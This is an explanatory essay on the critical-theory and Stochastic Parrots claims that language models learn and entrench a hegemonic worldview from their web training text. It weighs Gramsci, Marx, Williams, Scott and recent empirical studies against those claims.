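# The claim that language models learn a hegemonic worldview from their training text

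## What the claim says and how a model comes by its text

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Critics argue that these collections give too much weight to the views of dominant social groups, and that the models repeat and reinforce those views. The best-known wording of the argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argues that large datasets of internet text "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints".

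The word "hegemonic" comes from Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937), an Italian communist leader who developed the idea in Mussolini's prisons. He used "hegemony" for rule that rests largely on consent, because others have come to see the leading group's outlook as natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* adds that force usually backs this consent, and that the consent develops in schools, churches, newspapers and private associations. Gramsci called the unexamined and often contradictory beliefs that people take for granted "common sense". Acaroglu and colleagues (2022) write in *Antonio Gramsci* that maintaining a widespread common sense is a key part of what he meant by hegemony. The dominant viewpoint is therefore the outlook of whichever group a critic says holds hegemony.

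One familiar explanation of poverty is that poor people made bad choices or did not work hard enough. A Gramscian would call this explanation hegemonic because anyone who accepts it has little reason to question how wealth came to be distributed as it is, and poor people who accept it will blame themselves before they blame their landlords. AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025) reports a poll of 1,121 US adults in which 62% called personal choices a major factor in why people remain in poverty, compared with 46% for unfair systems, 41% for lack of government support and 19% for bad luck. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must have named both. That fits Gramsci's picture of common sense as a jumble of ideas, but it is also what one would expect if poverty has several causes.

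### From writing to use

A model's training text is made up of what people have written, and much of what people know and say is never written down. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture on Gramsci and AI, describes the case of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that had three decades of spoken Māori on tape. To get software that could transcribe the tapes, it had to recruit 2,500 speakers, who recorded 300 hours of speech in ten days.

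Only some writing goes online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) reports that most training text comes from fewer than twenty of the world's 7,613 documented languages. It also reports that Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has very little presence on the platforms that matter most for training. Nine of the ten largest Wikipedias are in European languages. The tenth is in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and Zuckerman points out that a Swedish user generated most of it with a program.

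A program called a crawler then follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, became a shared base for much work on language models, although its makers did not intend it for that purpose. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, and crawlers may miss pages that few others link to.

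Developers then discard much of the collected text. A quality filter, which is either a rule or a classifier (a program trained to sort items into categories), selects which documents to keep. Bender and colleagues describe one of each. The rule used for C4, a widely used collection of web text, discarded any page containing one of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a classifier to select the web pages that most resembled Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit.

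Developers train a language model on a corpus, a collection of text. Zuckerman found that his blog had supplied 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to one corpus, C4, making it the 42,458th largest contributor. Wikipedia ranked second and the *New York Times* fourth. Global Voices, a site he helps to run that carries writing from outside the rich countries, ranked 876th.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in the corpus. Given "the car drove down the", it should come to rate "road" as likelier than "sofa". In the usual set-up, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to make the following quantity small:

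$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the corpus and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. $L$ falls as the model assigns more probability to what people wrote. Suppose a corpus contains a hundred passages beginning "people are poor because", of which 70 go on to cite poor people's choices and 30 cite low wages. For these passages, $L$ is smallest when the model assigns the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model learns these proportions from the text without anyone giving it instructions about poverty.

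This stage produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on chosen examples and ratings. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) divides this into instruction tuning, where the examples pair a request with a suitable response, and alignment, which developers add because a model without it is prone to offensive, harmful or unreliable output. In a common method of alignment, people compare answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and some companies now write that down at length, as Anthropic has in the constitution for its Claude models. English also dominates the instruction data and the tests developers use to judge the result.

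People continue to shape the output once a model is in use. The company that offers a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users seldom see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Zuckerman attributes this to programmers rewriting the system prompt, which requires no change to the corpus. Finally, users post some chatbot output on the web, where the next crawler can collect it.

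### Three claims in one

The critics' claim has three parts, and each can be true or false separately:

1. Composition: the corpus overrepresents a dominant viewpoint.
2. Transmission: the model takes that viewpoint over from the corpus, or enlarges it.
3. Entrenchment: wide use of the model makes the viewpoint harder to contest.

A claim about composition needs a baseline, which is the distribution of views or speakers with which one compares the corpus. A view or group is overrepresented if its share of the corpus is larger than its share of the baseline. The choice of baseline can decide the answer. Zuckerman offers Apertus, an open Swiss model whose corpus is 40% non-English, as an example of linguistic diversity. Its corpus is diverse compared with those of most other models, but still heavily English compared with the world's population. Bender and colleagues do name a baseline for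 opinions in US and UK English. They say that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up more of the training data than their prevalence in the general population would warrant.

Even if a corpus carries a hegemonic worldview, a model trained on it may not, since post-training may push the model away from what the corpus contained. A model trained on a perfectly balanced corpus could also acquire a slant from the people who rated its answers, in which case the critics would be right that the model has a slant but wrong about its source. Examining base models before any later training would help tell these cases apart, but companies seldom report on models at that stage, according to Murray-Rust and colleagues.

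Amplifying a viewpoint is also different from absorbing it, and means giving it a larger share of the model's output than it had in the corpus. In the invented example, a program that picks continuations at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, will produce text blaming poor people's choices about 70% of the time, the same share as in the corpus, while a program that always picks the most likely continuation will do so every time. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the training objective, arguing that next-token prediction favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. That isn't quite right for the invented example, where the objective rewards keeping the other 30% at 30% and the amplification comes from how the program picks continuations. But real models never fit their corpus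 perfectly, and they plausibly fit uncommon views poorly.

Entrenchment concerns society over time, so no test of a model can establish it alone. Zuckerman describes two routes. In the first, if the text that models write carries the values of their training data, and later models train on that text, those values have an advantage in every generation. He calls them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), a label coined for the populations that psychology has mostly studied. The second route is moderation. Meta has used a hate-speech detector based on a multilingual model that performs worse in languages with little text online. If such a detector wrongly removes posts in Burmese, those posts will be missing from the next corpus collected from the web. Both routes are possible, but showing that they have made a viewpoint harder to contest would take evidence about people.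 A slant that came from a system prompt rather than the corpus could become just as entrenched if enough people read the answers.

### Hegemonic, common, biased, false, offensive

Writers on this subject often slide between "hegemonic" and several easier words.

A hegemonic view need not be the most common one. In the poll on poverty, personal choices came well ahead, but respondents could call as many causes "major" as they liked. When Pew Research Center (2020) asked 12,638 US adults for the main reason that people are poor, 71% said that they had faced more obstacles in life and only 26% that they had not worked as hard. The two surveys show that the most common answer depends on how one asks. They can't establish a shift in opinion over the five years between them, because the wording also changed. The answer that a Gramscian would call hegemonic isn't the most common one abroad either.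 In Pew Research Center's *Factors seen as contributing to economic inequality*, which covers 36 countries, the political influence of the rich was the factor that most people blamed in 31.

The critics then have to explain in what sense an outlook that so many people reject rules by consent. Gramsci's answer was that people often hold beliefs that their own conduct contradicts. Someone may tell a pollster that the rich have too much power and still go along with the arrangement. This is a fair answer, but it makes a claim of hegemony hard to refute with a poll, and a sceptic will count that against the claim.

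Bias is a deviation from a standard, and Murray-Rust and colleagues stress that the word therefore always implies "relative to" something. They cite a survey by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term. A lender's software can be biased relative to a law against discrimination. But a hegemonic viewpoint may not deviate from any accepted standard, because hegemony partly means that the accepted standards come from the leading group's outlook.

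A hegemonic belief can still be true. Zuckerman describes a preprint in which five language models judged pairs of contradictory statements, such as that the earth is 6,000 years old or billions of years old. The models' answers, including Grok's, agreed on nearly everything and generally matched scientific opinion and a broadly liberal worldview. Zuckerman shares most of those values but still reads the agreement as a sign of hegemony, because it reflects who got to write the web. Showing that the beliefs are true would not rebut his argument, which is about where they come from.

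Text is offensive because of how it treats or addresses people, and a filter can catch some of it by looking for particular words. A courteous newspaper column that assumes throughout that the poor are idle would pass the C4 word list, while a friendly post on a gay forum might not. For Bender and colleagues, offensive and hegemonic views overlap, since they count openly racist and misogynistic views among those that a hegemonic skew favours.

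### The positions in dispute

Critical theorists who follow Gramsci hold that the written record of an unequal society already carries the common sense of its ruling groups, so a model trained on that record learns that common sense. Bender and colleagues hold that each step in producing the training text, from internet access to filtering, favours people with a hegemonic outlook, and that models then amplify the resulting imbalance.

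One reply grants that models have a slant but attributes it to something other than the corpus, such as the developers. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes the ideological stance of models as reflecting their developers' worldview. The other reply is that there is no neutral corpus to measure a skew against. Murray-Rust and colleagues find no such standard for general use and would rather ask about a model's positionality, the social position from which something is said and that shapes what is said.

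## The critical-theory case that recorded text carries a ruling common sense

Long before language models existed, Marxists argued that written culture favours the powerful. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of 1845–46 first published in full in 1932, Marx and Engels wrote that "the ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas." They argued that the class that owns the means of material production, such as land and factories, also controls the means of "mental production", which in the 1840s would have included printing presses and newspapers. As a result, they wrote, the ideas of people who lack these means are, "generally speaking", subject to the ideas of those who have them.

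"Subject" could mean two things here. Poor people might have ideas of their own that seldom reach print, which is exclusion, or they might come to believe what the rich believe, which is consent. Either would tilt the written record towards the rich, but the objections below are much stronger against one than the other.

Marx and Engels also noticed that ruling ideas seldom look like they belong to anyone in particular. A class that wants to rule has to present its interest as everybody's and its ideas as the only rational ones. In their example, crown, aristocracy and bourgeoisie are fighting over power in a country, so the separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine and people call it an "eternal law". They thought there was some truth at first in a rising class's claim to represent everybody, because it does share interests with the other groups that the old rulers kept down.

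### Rule by consent

Gramsci developed the idea of consent. According to Zuckerman, he was obsessed with why revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar unrest in the factories of Turin, which he had cheered on as a journalist, ended in Mussolini. In notes made between 1929 and 1935, published in English as *Selections from Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci distinguishes two levels of rule. The state commands and punishes, while the leading group exercises hegemony in civil society, the organisations that people usually call private. Most people give "spontaneous" consent to the general direction of social life. Gramsci put the word in quotation marks because he thought this consent came from the prestige, and the resulting trust, that the leading group gains from its position in production. The state uses force against those who withhold consent and holds it in reserve for times when consent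 fails more widely.

Intellectuals do much to organise this consent. Gramsci stretched the word to cover anyone whose social function is to organise or instruct other people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists managers, technicians, bureaucrats and scientists among them. In the Italian countryside they were the priest, the lawyer, the notary, the teacher and the doctor, who connected peasants with the authorities and usually lived better than the peasants did. Gramsci says the peasant has a double attitude to such people, hoping that one of his sons will become a priest but also envying the educated and sometimes pretending to despise them. This matters for a theory about text because these people wrote the village's sermons, contracts and school reports, while few peasants left written accounts of what they thought of them.

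The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting common sense as a fragmentary mix of superstition, folklore and moral rules, often with a religious origin. Gramsci worried that it encouraged resignation, but he also found in it a "healthy nucleus" of good sense, the practical and realistic attitudes that people could build into something more coherent. Acaroglu and colleagues give climate science and the critique of political economy as examples of coherent accounts that people develop in opposition to common belief.

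Two more of Gramsci's terms appear in writing about AI. A historic bloc is a combination of classes and other groups, joined politically and culturally under a particular hegemony. A war of position is the slow work of winning support across civil society before taking formal power. Gramsci contrasted it with a war of manoeuvre, a direct assault on the state, which he thought had worked in Russia because civil society there was weak. He thought revolutionaries in the West would have to fight a war of position instead.

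The Welsh critic Raymond Williams thought that Marxists kept treating hegemony as uniform and static. *Base and Superstructure in Marxist Cultural Theory* (1973) argues that a merely imposed ideology would be much easier to overthrow. Williams describes hegemony as a whole body of practices and expectations that confirm one another as people live them. Schools usually do the most to pass it on, partly through what he calls the selective tradition, which emphasizes some meanings from the past and present, drops others, and dilutes others until they no longer trouble anyone. Martin Luther King's legacy is a plausible example, since far more people can quote his dream of racial harmony than his demands for a guaranteed income.

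Williams also insisted that no dominant culture takes in everything people do. He distinguished it from residual culture, which survives from an earlier order and still matters to people, and emergent culture, which comes from new groups outside the ruling class. ReviseSociology's *Raymond Williams* (2022), a page for sociology students, explains that either can be alternative, coexisting with the dominant culture without challenging it, or oppositional. A monastery that keeps out of politics would be residual and alternative, and a new tenants' movement that refuses to pay rent would be emergent and oppositional.

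### From the theory to a corpus

None of these writers lived to see a large language model, so the step from hegemony to a training corpus is other people's work. One can set it out in four premises:

1. In an unequal society, institutions in which the leading group has the most influence largely decide what people write, publish and keep.
2. The written record therefore carries that group's common sense, much of it as things the writers saw no need to argue for.
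3. A model trained to predict that record learns its common sense along with everything else.
4. The model gives this common sense back as general knowledge, with little sign of whose it was.

The argument does not require that anyone intended the result, or that crawlers missed pages or filters removed them. Its first two premises concern who wrote and what survived, so copying every surviving document in the world would not change whether they are true. Bender and colleagues put more weight on the steps between the web and the corpus, and a reader could accept either argument without the other.

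The first premise is plausible if "largely decide" means what Williams meant by determination, namely setting limits and exerting pressure. Newspapers, universities and publishers make some things easy to write for a living and others hard. The premise is false if it means control, because people and crawlers can access *The German Ideology* for free at the Marxists Internet Archive. Omissions from the written record are harder to see. Counterfire, a British socialist site, quotes a passage in which Gramsci says that seemingly spontaneous revolts did have conscious leaders, but that their leadership left "no reliable document". Historians can sometimes infer from police files that such leaders existed, but a model trained on those files would learn mostly what the police thought.

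Gramscian writers tend to pass over a difficulty with the second premise, which is that people often don't write down what they take for granted. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) that "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" in a large body of text. If the same is true of social beliefs, a corpus might contain few direct statements of the ruling common sense and many arguments about it. A Gramscian can reply that assumptions show in how people word things. A columnist who asks why poor families don't budget better has assumed a good deal about poverty without stating it, and a model that learns to write such columns will learn to make the same assumption. I think this is indirect evidence of common sense, so counting explicit opinions in a corpus could miss most of what the critics have in mind.

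The third premise follows fairly directly from how pretraining works, at least for base models.

Marx and Engels offer an argument for the fourth premise in their criticism of historians. They complained that historians detach ideas from the people who held them and from the conditions those people lived in, and then write as if "honour" or "freedom" had governed an age by itself. Something similar happens to newspaper columns in pretraining. A newspaper reader can look at the byline and ask who owns the paper, but a chatbot trained on ten thousand such columns will usually give an answer without attributing it to anyone. This is partly the developers' choice, since they could train a chatbot to attribute contested claims to the people who make them.

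### Zuckerman's historic bloc

Zuckerman's November 2025 lecture in Copenhagen applies Gramsci directly. Wikipedians, bloggers, forum users, reporters and academics filled the early web. Zuckerman calls them a historic bloc, counts himself among them, and says that their values are now embedded in every large model. In Gramsci's account, hegemony is fragile and needs constant renewal. Zuckerman argues that language models automate this renewal, partly because their output is recycled into new corpora. He calls the models "inherently conservative technologies" because the values they absorb are hard to change.

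His best evidence bears on the third premise. Researchers took a model trained on C4 and asked it questions with no right answer, such as which of two women taking classes together, one Arab and one Jewish, was the bad driver. The model favoured Jewish characters over Arab or Muslim ones. A model trained on the *New York Times* showed a smaller gap, and one trained on text from Al Jazeera showed none, so the choice of text made a difference. But a prejudice about drivers is simpler than a common sense that makes a social order look natural, so these results are only indirect evidence that models learn such a common sense.

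On the fourth premise, Zuckerman describes a Kashmiri colleague who asks ChatGPT for writing prompts. It does well with a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar, the largest city in Kashmir, it supplies generic details of a developing country that would fool an American but not a Kashmiri. Zuckerman worries that models will fill such gaps with what outsiders imagine. A gap is harder to notice in a fluent answer than on a library shelf with no books on Srinagar. This is one anecdote about one subject, though it is easy to check with other cities.

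Zuckerman's bloc isn't quite Gramsci's, because bloggers and Wikipedia editors do not own much, and he cites research that places models somewhat to the left of the average American voter. Elon Musk does own a model company, but by Zuckerman's account he has struggled to make Grok share his politics, which suggests that control of material production does not simply bring control of mental production. Marx and Engels partly accounted for such conflicts, since they expected the thinkers of a ruling class to quarrel with its active members until the class itself was in danger. The model answers that Zuckerman reports, about climate change or Donald Trump, don't put anyone's ownership at risk. Asking models whether tenants should own their buildings, or workers their firms, would better test whether a ruling class in the Marxist sense has left its common sense in the corpus.

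A reader who commented on the published lecture proposed adding Williams's categories, and saw Te Hiku Media's work with Māori speech as a combination of residual and emergent culture. The categories also raise a doubt about the word "conservative". Old books are free to copy once their copyright has expired, so a corpus may hold plenty of Victorian moralising that no ruling group now professes, along with last year's slang. A model trained on this mixture is conservative in that it learns only from what people have already written, but it doesn't necessarily favour whoever rules now.

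### Weatherby's ideology machine

Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, treats language models more as a way of seeing culture than as a threat to it. His 2023 Jacobin essay, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine*, opens with a statement from a Vanderbilt University diversity office after a shooting at Michigan State University. The statement was boilerplate about community and caring for one another, notable only for a footnote crediting ChatGPT with the first draft. The office apologised the next day. Weatherby argues that such systems "bring ideology to the surface, and they do it quantitatively", which he says has never happened before.

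"Quantitatively" could refer to the model's probabilities. Gramsci had to piece common sense together from folklore, newspapers and popular fiction. Anyone with access to a well-fitted base model could read some of it from these probabilities, such as the 0.7 for blaming poor people's choices in the earlier invented example.

That would be a real gain for the study of ideology, but the number estimates how often people write something, which may differ from how many believe it. Frequency alone also doesn't make a sentence ideological. "Road" is very likely to follow "the car drove down the", but that doesn't benefit any class. Somebody still has to argue that a particular likely sentence helps a particular group to rule, and the model's probabilities can't settle that. In the Vanderbilt case, ChatGPT had also gone through post-training, so its soothing tone could have come from OpenAI's raters.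 But university offices were writing in much the same tone before ChatGPT existed, which is presumably why the draft seemed usable.

Weatherby (2025), in *Language Machines, Cultural AI and the End of Remainder Humanism*, develops the thesis in a book that includes a chapter on the "packaged semantics" of generated culture. He holds that models produce culture and do not simulate thinking, and places their output on a spectrum from poetry to ideology. He draws on structuralism, which holds that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. On this view, a system that has learned those relations can handle meaning without having a mind. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, picks out an aside that captures the position well, in which Weatherby grants that language is not the same as thought or meaning but adds that he cannot convey even this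 without using language.

This puts Weatherby at odds with Bender, another critic of the models. In an interview with Robin Manley, he discusses what he calls "remainder humanism", roughly the habit of defining the human as whatever machines cannot yet do, and finds it in the arguments of both Bender and Noam Chomsky. Weatherby's view helps the argument about hegemony because it allows a model to carry ideology without believing it. But the argument doesn't need his view, since a machine can spread ideas whether or not it handles meaning, as a photocopier does when it copies a manifesto. Weatherby's idea has also reached readers outside the socialist press. Sean Barnes's review *Language Machines* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats the claim that models are ideology machines as a striking one for analysts to consider.

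### Artificial common sense

Murru and Selva (2025), in *Senso comune artificiale*, looked for such a common sense in chatbots' answers. They start from the term's double meaning. Computer scientists use "common sense" for the broad understanding of the world that a good model should have, and they test models for it. For Gramsci, the same stock of unquestioned knowledge contains a society's hegemonic ideology. Murru and Selva suspected that chatbots offer a generic version of it, which sounds plausible because it could have come from anyone, and then adapt it to whoever is asking.

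In November 2024 the researchers questioned ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about surrogacy, which Italy had recently made a crime even for Italians who arrange it abroad. The user began each conversation by claiming to be an Italian man or woman who was right-wing, left-wing or of no stated politics. Using these six profiles with both chatbots gave twelve opening conversations. The researchers then asked why Italy bans surrogacy when other countries allow it, what positions Italians take, what the chatbot itself thought and what the user should do. They compared the arguments in the answers, their order and the choice of words.

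Both chatbots began their answers about surrogacy with the law, then covered ethical and religious views, the risk that poor women would be exploited, and medical or psychological consequences. They gave a feminist argument about women's freedom to decide only to left-wing women. Women with no stated politics heard more about religion than men did. ChatGPT told them that Catholic doctrine influences Italian culture, and Claude mentioned religious groups to them but not to the men. ChatGPT told right-wing women that the public was united against surrogacy, but told left-wing men that the debate was complex and polarised. Murru and Selva conclude that the main danger is less that chatbots give false information than that standard ways of talking gradually become fixed. They argue that a "stereotyped variety" looks like pluralism while pushing unusual positions further to the margin.

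The researchers deliberately ran each conversation only once. Chatbots answer partly at random, so any answer is one that a real user might get, and the researchers thought that was enough for an interpretive study. A single run can show that such answers occur, but not that Claude brings up religion with women more often than with men, because a second run might have gone the other way. The advice question also differed by sex. Women asked what the chatbot would advise, while men asked how an Italian man goes about using surrogacy. The evidence is stronger for the arguments that recur across the conversations, although starting with the law does not seem sinister when the user may be about to break it.

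A larger worry is that almost any result could be taken to support the conclusion. The chatbots told people different things, which counts as stereotyped variety, but telling everyone the same thing would have counted as standardisation. Williams gives some support for this reading, since he held that a dominant culture tolerates real disagreement within certain limits. But researchers then have to state those limits before looking at the answers. Murru and Selva come closest to doing so when they observe that the chatbots' feminism was the liberal kind, which they regard as today's hegemonic version. Another researcher could write down in advance the arguments that socialist feminists make about surrogacy and count how often a chatbot gives them to an ordinary user.

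### Whether subordinate groups believe it

The argument so far assumes that a leading group's outlook comes to seem natural to others. Three British sociologists, Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan S. Turner, attacked that idea in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They argued that ruling ideas have mostly served to hold the ruling class itself together. In medieval Europe, Christian teaching on marriage and family helped landowners pass on their estates intact, while many peasants were only loosely attached to the official religion. In modern societies, schools and mass media carry ideas to nearly everyone, but in their view those ideas are no longer very coherent, and workers go along with the system mainly because they need the wages.

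Marx and Engels had made a similar point in the same manuscript. They wrote that the philosophers' abstract notions do not exist for the mass of workers, and that if workers ever held such notions, religion for example, circumstances had long since dissolved them. They were far too confident about religion, but the passage fits better with the reading that the poor lack the means to publish their views than with the reading that they share the views of the rich.

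If Abercrombie, Hill and Turner are right, exclusion can still skew the record. A ruling class that employs most professional writers will fill the archives with its own discussions, even if they are mostly among its own members. Their point about incoherence is a more serious objection because it challenges the second premise. If modern elites have no unified outlook, the record can't contain one. They also give a reason to doubt that models entrench anything, since a tenant who pays rent to avoid eviction will pay it whatever a chatbot tells her about poverty.

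James C. Scott, an American political scientist, took the case against consent further, with an argument the critics can use. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he distinguished the public transcript, what subordinates and the powerful say in front of each other, from the hidden transcript, what each group says out of the other's hearing. He drew on slavery, serfdom, caste and his own fieldwork in a Malaysian rice-growing village to argue that subordinates flatter and agree in public because speaking frankly is dangerous, and say something different among themselves. Anyone who studies only the public transcript will therefore conclude that subordinates consent.

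This weakens Gramsci's account of society and strengthens the claim that the record is skewed. A simple model shows why. Let $b$ be the share of people who hold the ruling view and $s$ the share of everyone else who nevertheless voice it in public. If each person writes the same amount, the ruling view's share of the public record is

$$r = b + (1-b)s$$

so it exceeds its share of actual believers by $(1-b)s$. Imagine a village of 100 in which 20 people think the landlord deserves his wealth. If 60 of the other 80 say so as well, to keep on his good side, then $s$ is 0.75 and $r$ is 0.8. A model trained on what the villagers write in public will learn that four in five approve of the landlord, when one in five does.

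Suppose that hegemony is complete and everyone sincerely approves of him. Then $b$ is 1, the excess is zero, and the record represents the villagers' opinions exactly. So a critic who believes that people fully consent can't also complain that the corpus overrepresents the ruling view compared with what people think. She would need another baseline, such as what the villagers would think under fairer conditions, which nobody can sample. Critics who rely on Scott can still compare the corpus with what people actually think, but they have to give up much of the claim that people consent.

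Assuming that everyone writes the same amount makes the record look more representative than it is, because much more of it came from Gramsci's priests and notaries. The web may have helped in another respect. People can complain about a landlord or a boss on an anonymous forum, where a crawler can find it, while most of their grandparents' complaints were spoken and never recorded. Private group chats remain out of reach. The powerful have hidden transcripts too, and these occasionally end up in a corpus. The Pile, an open collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes emails between employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Researchers could try to estimate roughly how much of the hidden transcript a corpus holds by comparing anonymous with signed text on the same subject.

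### When common sense contradicts itself

Gramsci did not think consent was complete. He thought common sense contained conflicting beliefs. The same person may believe, for example, that hard work pays and that there is one law for the rich and another for the poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted intellectuals to work on common sense from within instead of dismissing it.

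A record that carries this common sense will carry both halves of it, and a model that fits the record will learn both. It is therefore misleading to speak of a base model as having a single worldview. The model has learned many of the things people say, and the prompt strongly influences which of them it produces. It will write a landlord's letter to the local paper if prompted for one, or a tenant's. The training text also includes trade-union newsletters, the works of Gramsci and proverbs about crooked judges, wherever someone has put them online and no filter has removed them.

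This would not have reassured Gramsci much. He thought that common sense kept people passive because it was fragmentary, so that those who grumbled about the rich had no coherent account of what to do about them. A user who already suspects that the landlord's explanation is wrong can get a model to argue the point at length, but a user who has never doubted it is unlikely to ask. The answers that matter most for hegemony are therefore the ones a model gives to people who have not told it what they think. Murru and Selva's users with no stated politics, for example, got a set of conflicting positions with little about where these came from or whose interests they served. Gramsci might have recognised common sense in that list, but it is also what a developer would expect from a chatbot trained to be even-handed.

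## The Stochastic Parrots case that web text favours dominant groups and models amplify them

Bender and colleagues argue that the text developers collect from the web leaves many people out, and that the gaps favour the powerful. Their argument doesn't depend on Gramsci. They presented their paper at a computer science conference on fairness in March 2021, when training sets were growing fast. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on 16 gigabytes of text, and Switch-C, which it described in 2021, on 745. Bender and colleagues argue that even so large a collection doesn't represent the different ways people see the world, though they grant that it might seem bound to.

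The parrot in the title of "Stochastic Parrots" is the language model, which the paper describes as stringing together sequences of words from its training text according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. What the model repeats therefore depends on whose words are in that text. "Stochastic Parrots" follows text from the writer to the corpus and identifies four points at which people drop out. It argues that at each point the people who remain are more likely to "hew to a hegemonic viewpoint".

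### Four places where people drop out

People need to be online before a crawler can copy what they write, and internet access is more common among the young and in richer countries. Some sites also have more influence on training data than others. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 Pew survey, 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors from around the time of the Stochastic Parrots paper found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Men are about half of the population, so they were overrepresented on both sites. But the surveys didn't measure opinions. Reddit users hadn't written most of the pages they linked to, and a young man may well link to an article by an older woman.

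Harassment then drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite a researcher named Jones, who observed Twitter closely and documented several cases in which someone who had received death threats lost their account while the senders kept theirs. Sex workers, trans people, immigrants and disabled people were among those who faced harassment. Bender and colleagues infer a feedback loop, in which the people who stay shape the site to suit themselves and make it less welcoming to everyone else. Jones's cases show that such suspensions happened, but we can't tell from them how often they happened or how much text was lost as a result.

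People who leave an unfriendly site may write elsewhere, but a crawler has to find those pages before they can become training text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a community of older adults in the US and UK who blogged about age discrimination. Bender and colleagues reason that a crawler is less likely to find these blogs than blogs with more links in and out. They did not check this, though it follows from how crawlers work. Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it holds, so anyone with a list of the blogs could look them up.

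The last stage is quality filtering. Bender and colleagues write that what GPT-3's classifier removed, apart from unintelligible text, is "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". But they could read C4's list of forbidden words, which includes "twink", slang for a slim young gay man. They infer that banning such words must remove pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another. They had no count of those pages, although researchers have since measured part of what the list removed. The list also contains "swastika" and "white power", so it would have removed some of the white supremacist text that, according to the paper, is overrepresented in the corpus.

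Small biases at each stage can produce a large one at the end because they multiply. Suppose that half of all people hold the dominant outlook, and that each of the four stages is 1.2 times as likely to keep their text as anyone else's. The ratio of their text to everyone else's rises from 1 to $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$, and their share of the corpus rises from 50% to about 67%. If the filter were instead half as likely to keep their text as anyone else's, and the other three stages stayed the same, their share would be about 46%.

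The conclusion therefore depends on the size and direction of each bias, and Bender and colleagues have no figures for these at any stage. They also say that every step privileges the hegemonic viewpoint, although their conclusion requires only that the steps do so on balance.

### Which viewpoint they mean

Bender and colleagues never define "hegemonic". They come closest when they write that people who are privileged with respect to a society's racism, misogyny and ableism tend to be overrepresented in training data, and that what people write reflects their worldview.

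The argument is weakest where it infers what people think from who writes. Young American men on Reddit did not all think alike in 2016, and young Americans tend to hold more liberal views on race than their grandparents do, so a surplus of young American men is poor evidence for a surplus of white supremacists. Bender and colleagues claim that white supremacist views are more common in the training text than among the public, but they cite no poll of the public and no count of such text. They do cite Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. OpenAI put the whole set at slightly over 8 million documents, so these made up roughly 3.4% and 0.8%. Most people would want less, but nobody can say this is too much relative to the population without knowing how much of what people say to each other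 is of this kind. Unreliable news is also a much wider category than white supremacy.

Avowed white supremacy is also hard to describe as hegemonic in Gramsci's sense. An avowed white supremacist usually knows that he can't rely on schools and newspapers to make his opinions seem natural, as Gramsci's leading group can.

Other examples in the paper fit Gramsci much better. Bender and colleagues describe a continuum of bias. It runs from phrases such as "women doctors", which treats a doctor as a man unless stated otherwise, through openly disputed framings, such as "illegal" as opposed to "undocumented" immigrants, to slurs. They also imagine a writer who describes a woman's account of sexism as a "tantrum". The writer has made no claim about women in general, but a reader who carries on past the word has accepted that the sexism was normal and the woman childish. Any list of forbidden words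 would miss this assumption, as it would miss the columnist's assumption about poor families' budgets.

If the hegemonic viewpoint shows up mostly in word choices, such as calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", then the fact that most Wikipedia editors are men is better evidence for it, because a man may be slower to notice what is wrong with the word even if he holds no misogynistic beliefs. Researchers could test this by comparing how male and female editors describe the same events. Critics also disagree about which outlook is dominant, and Bender and colleagues' list of racist, sexist and ageist views is only one candidate.

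### Value-lock

Bender and colleagues use the term "value-lock" for the risk that technology built on language models will keep older, less inclusive ways of thinking in place after a society has begun to abandon them. The risk arises because people's views keep changing after a model's training text is collected. Social movements often work by changing how people talk, and a model trained on text from before a movement will suggest the old phrases to everyone who writes with its help.

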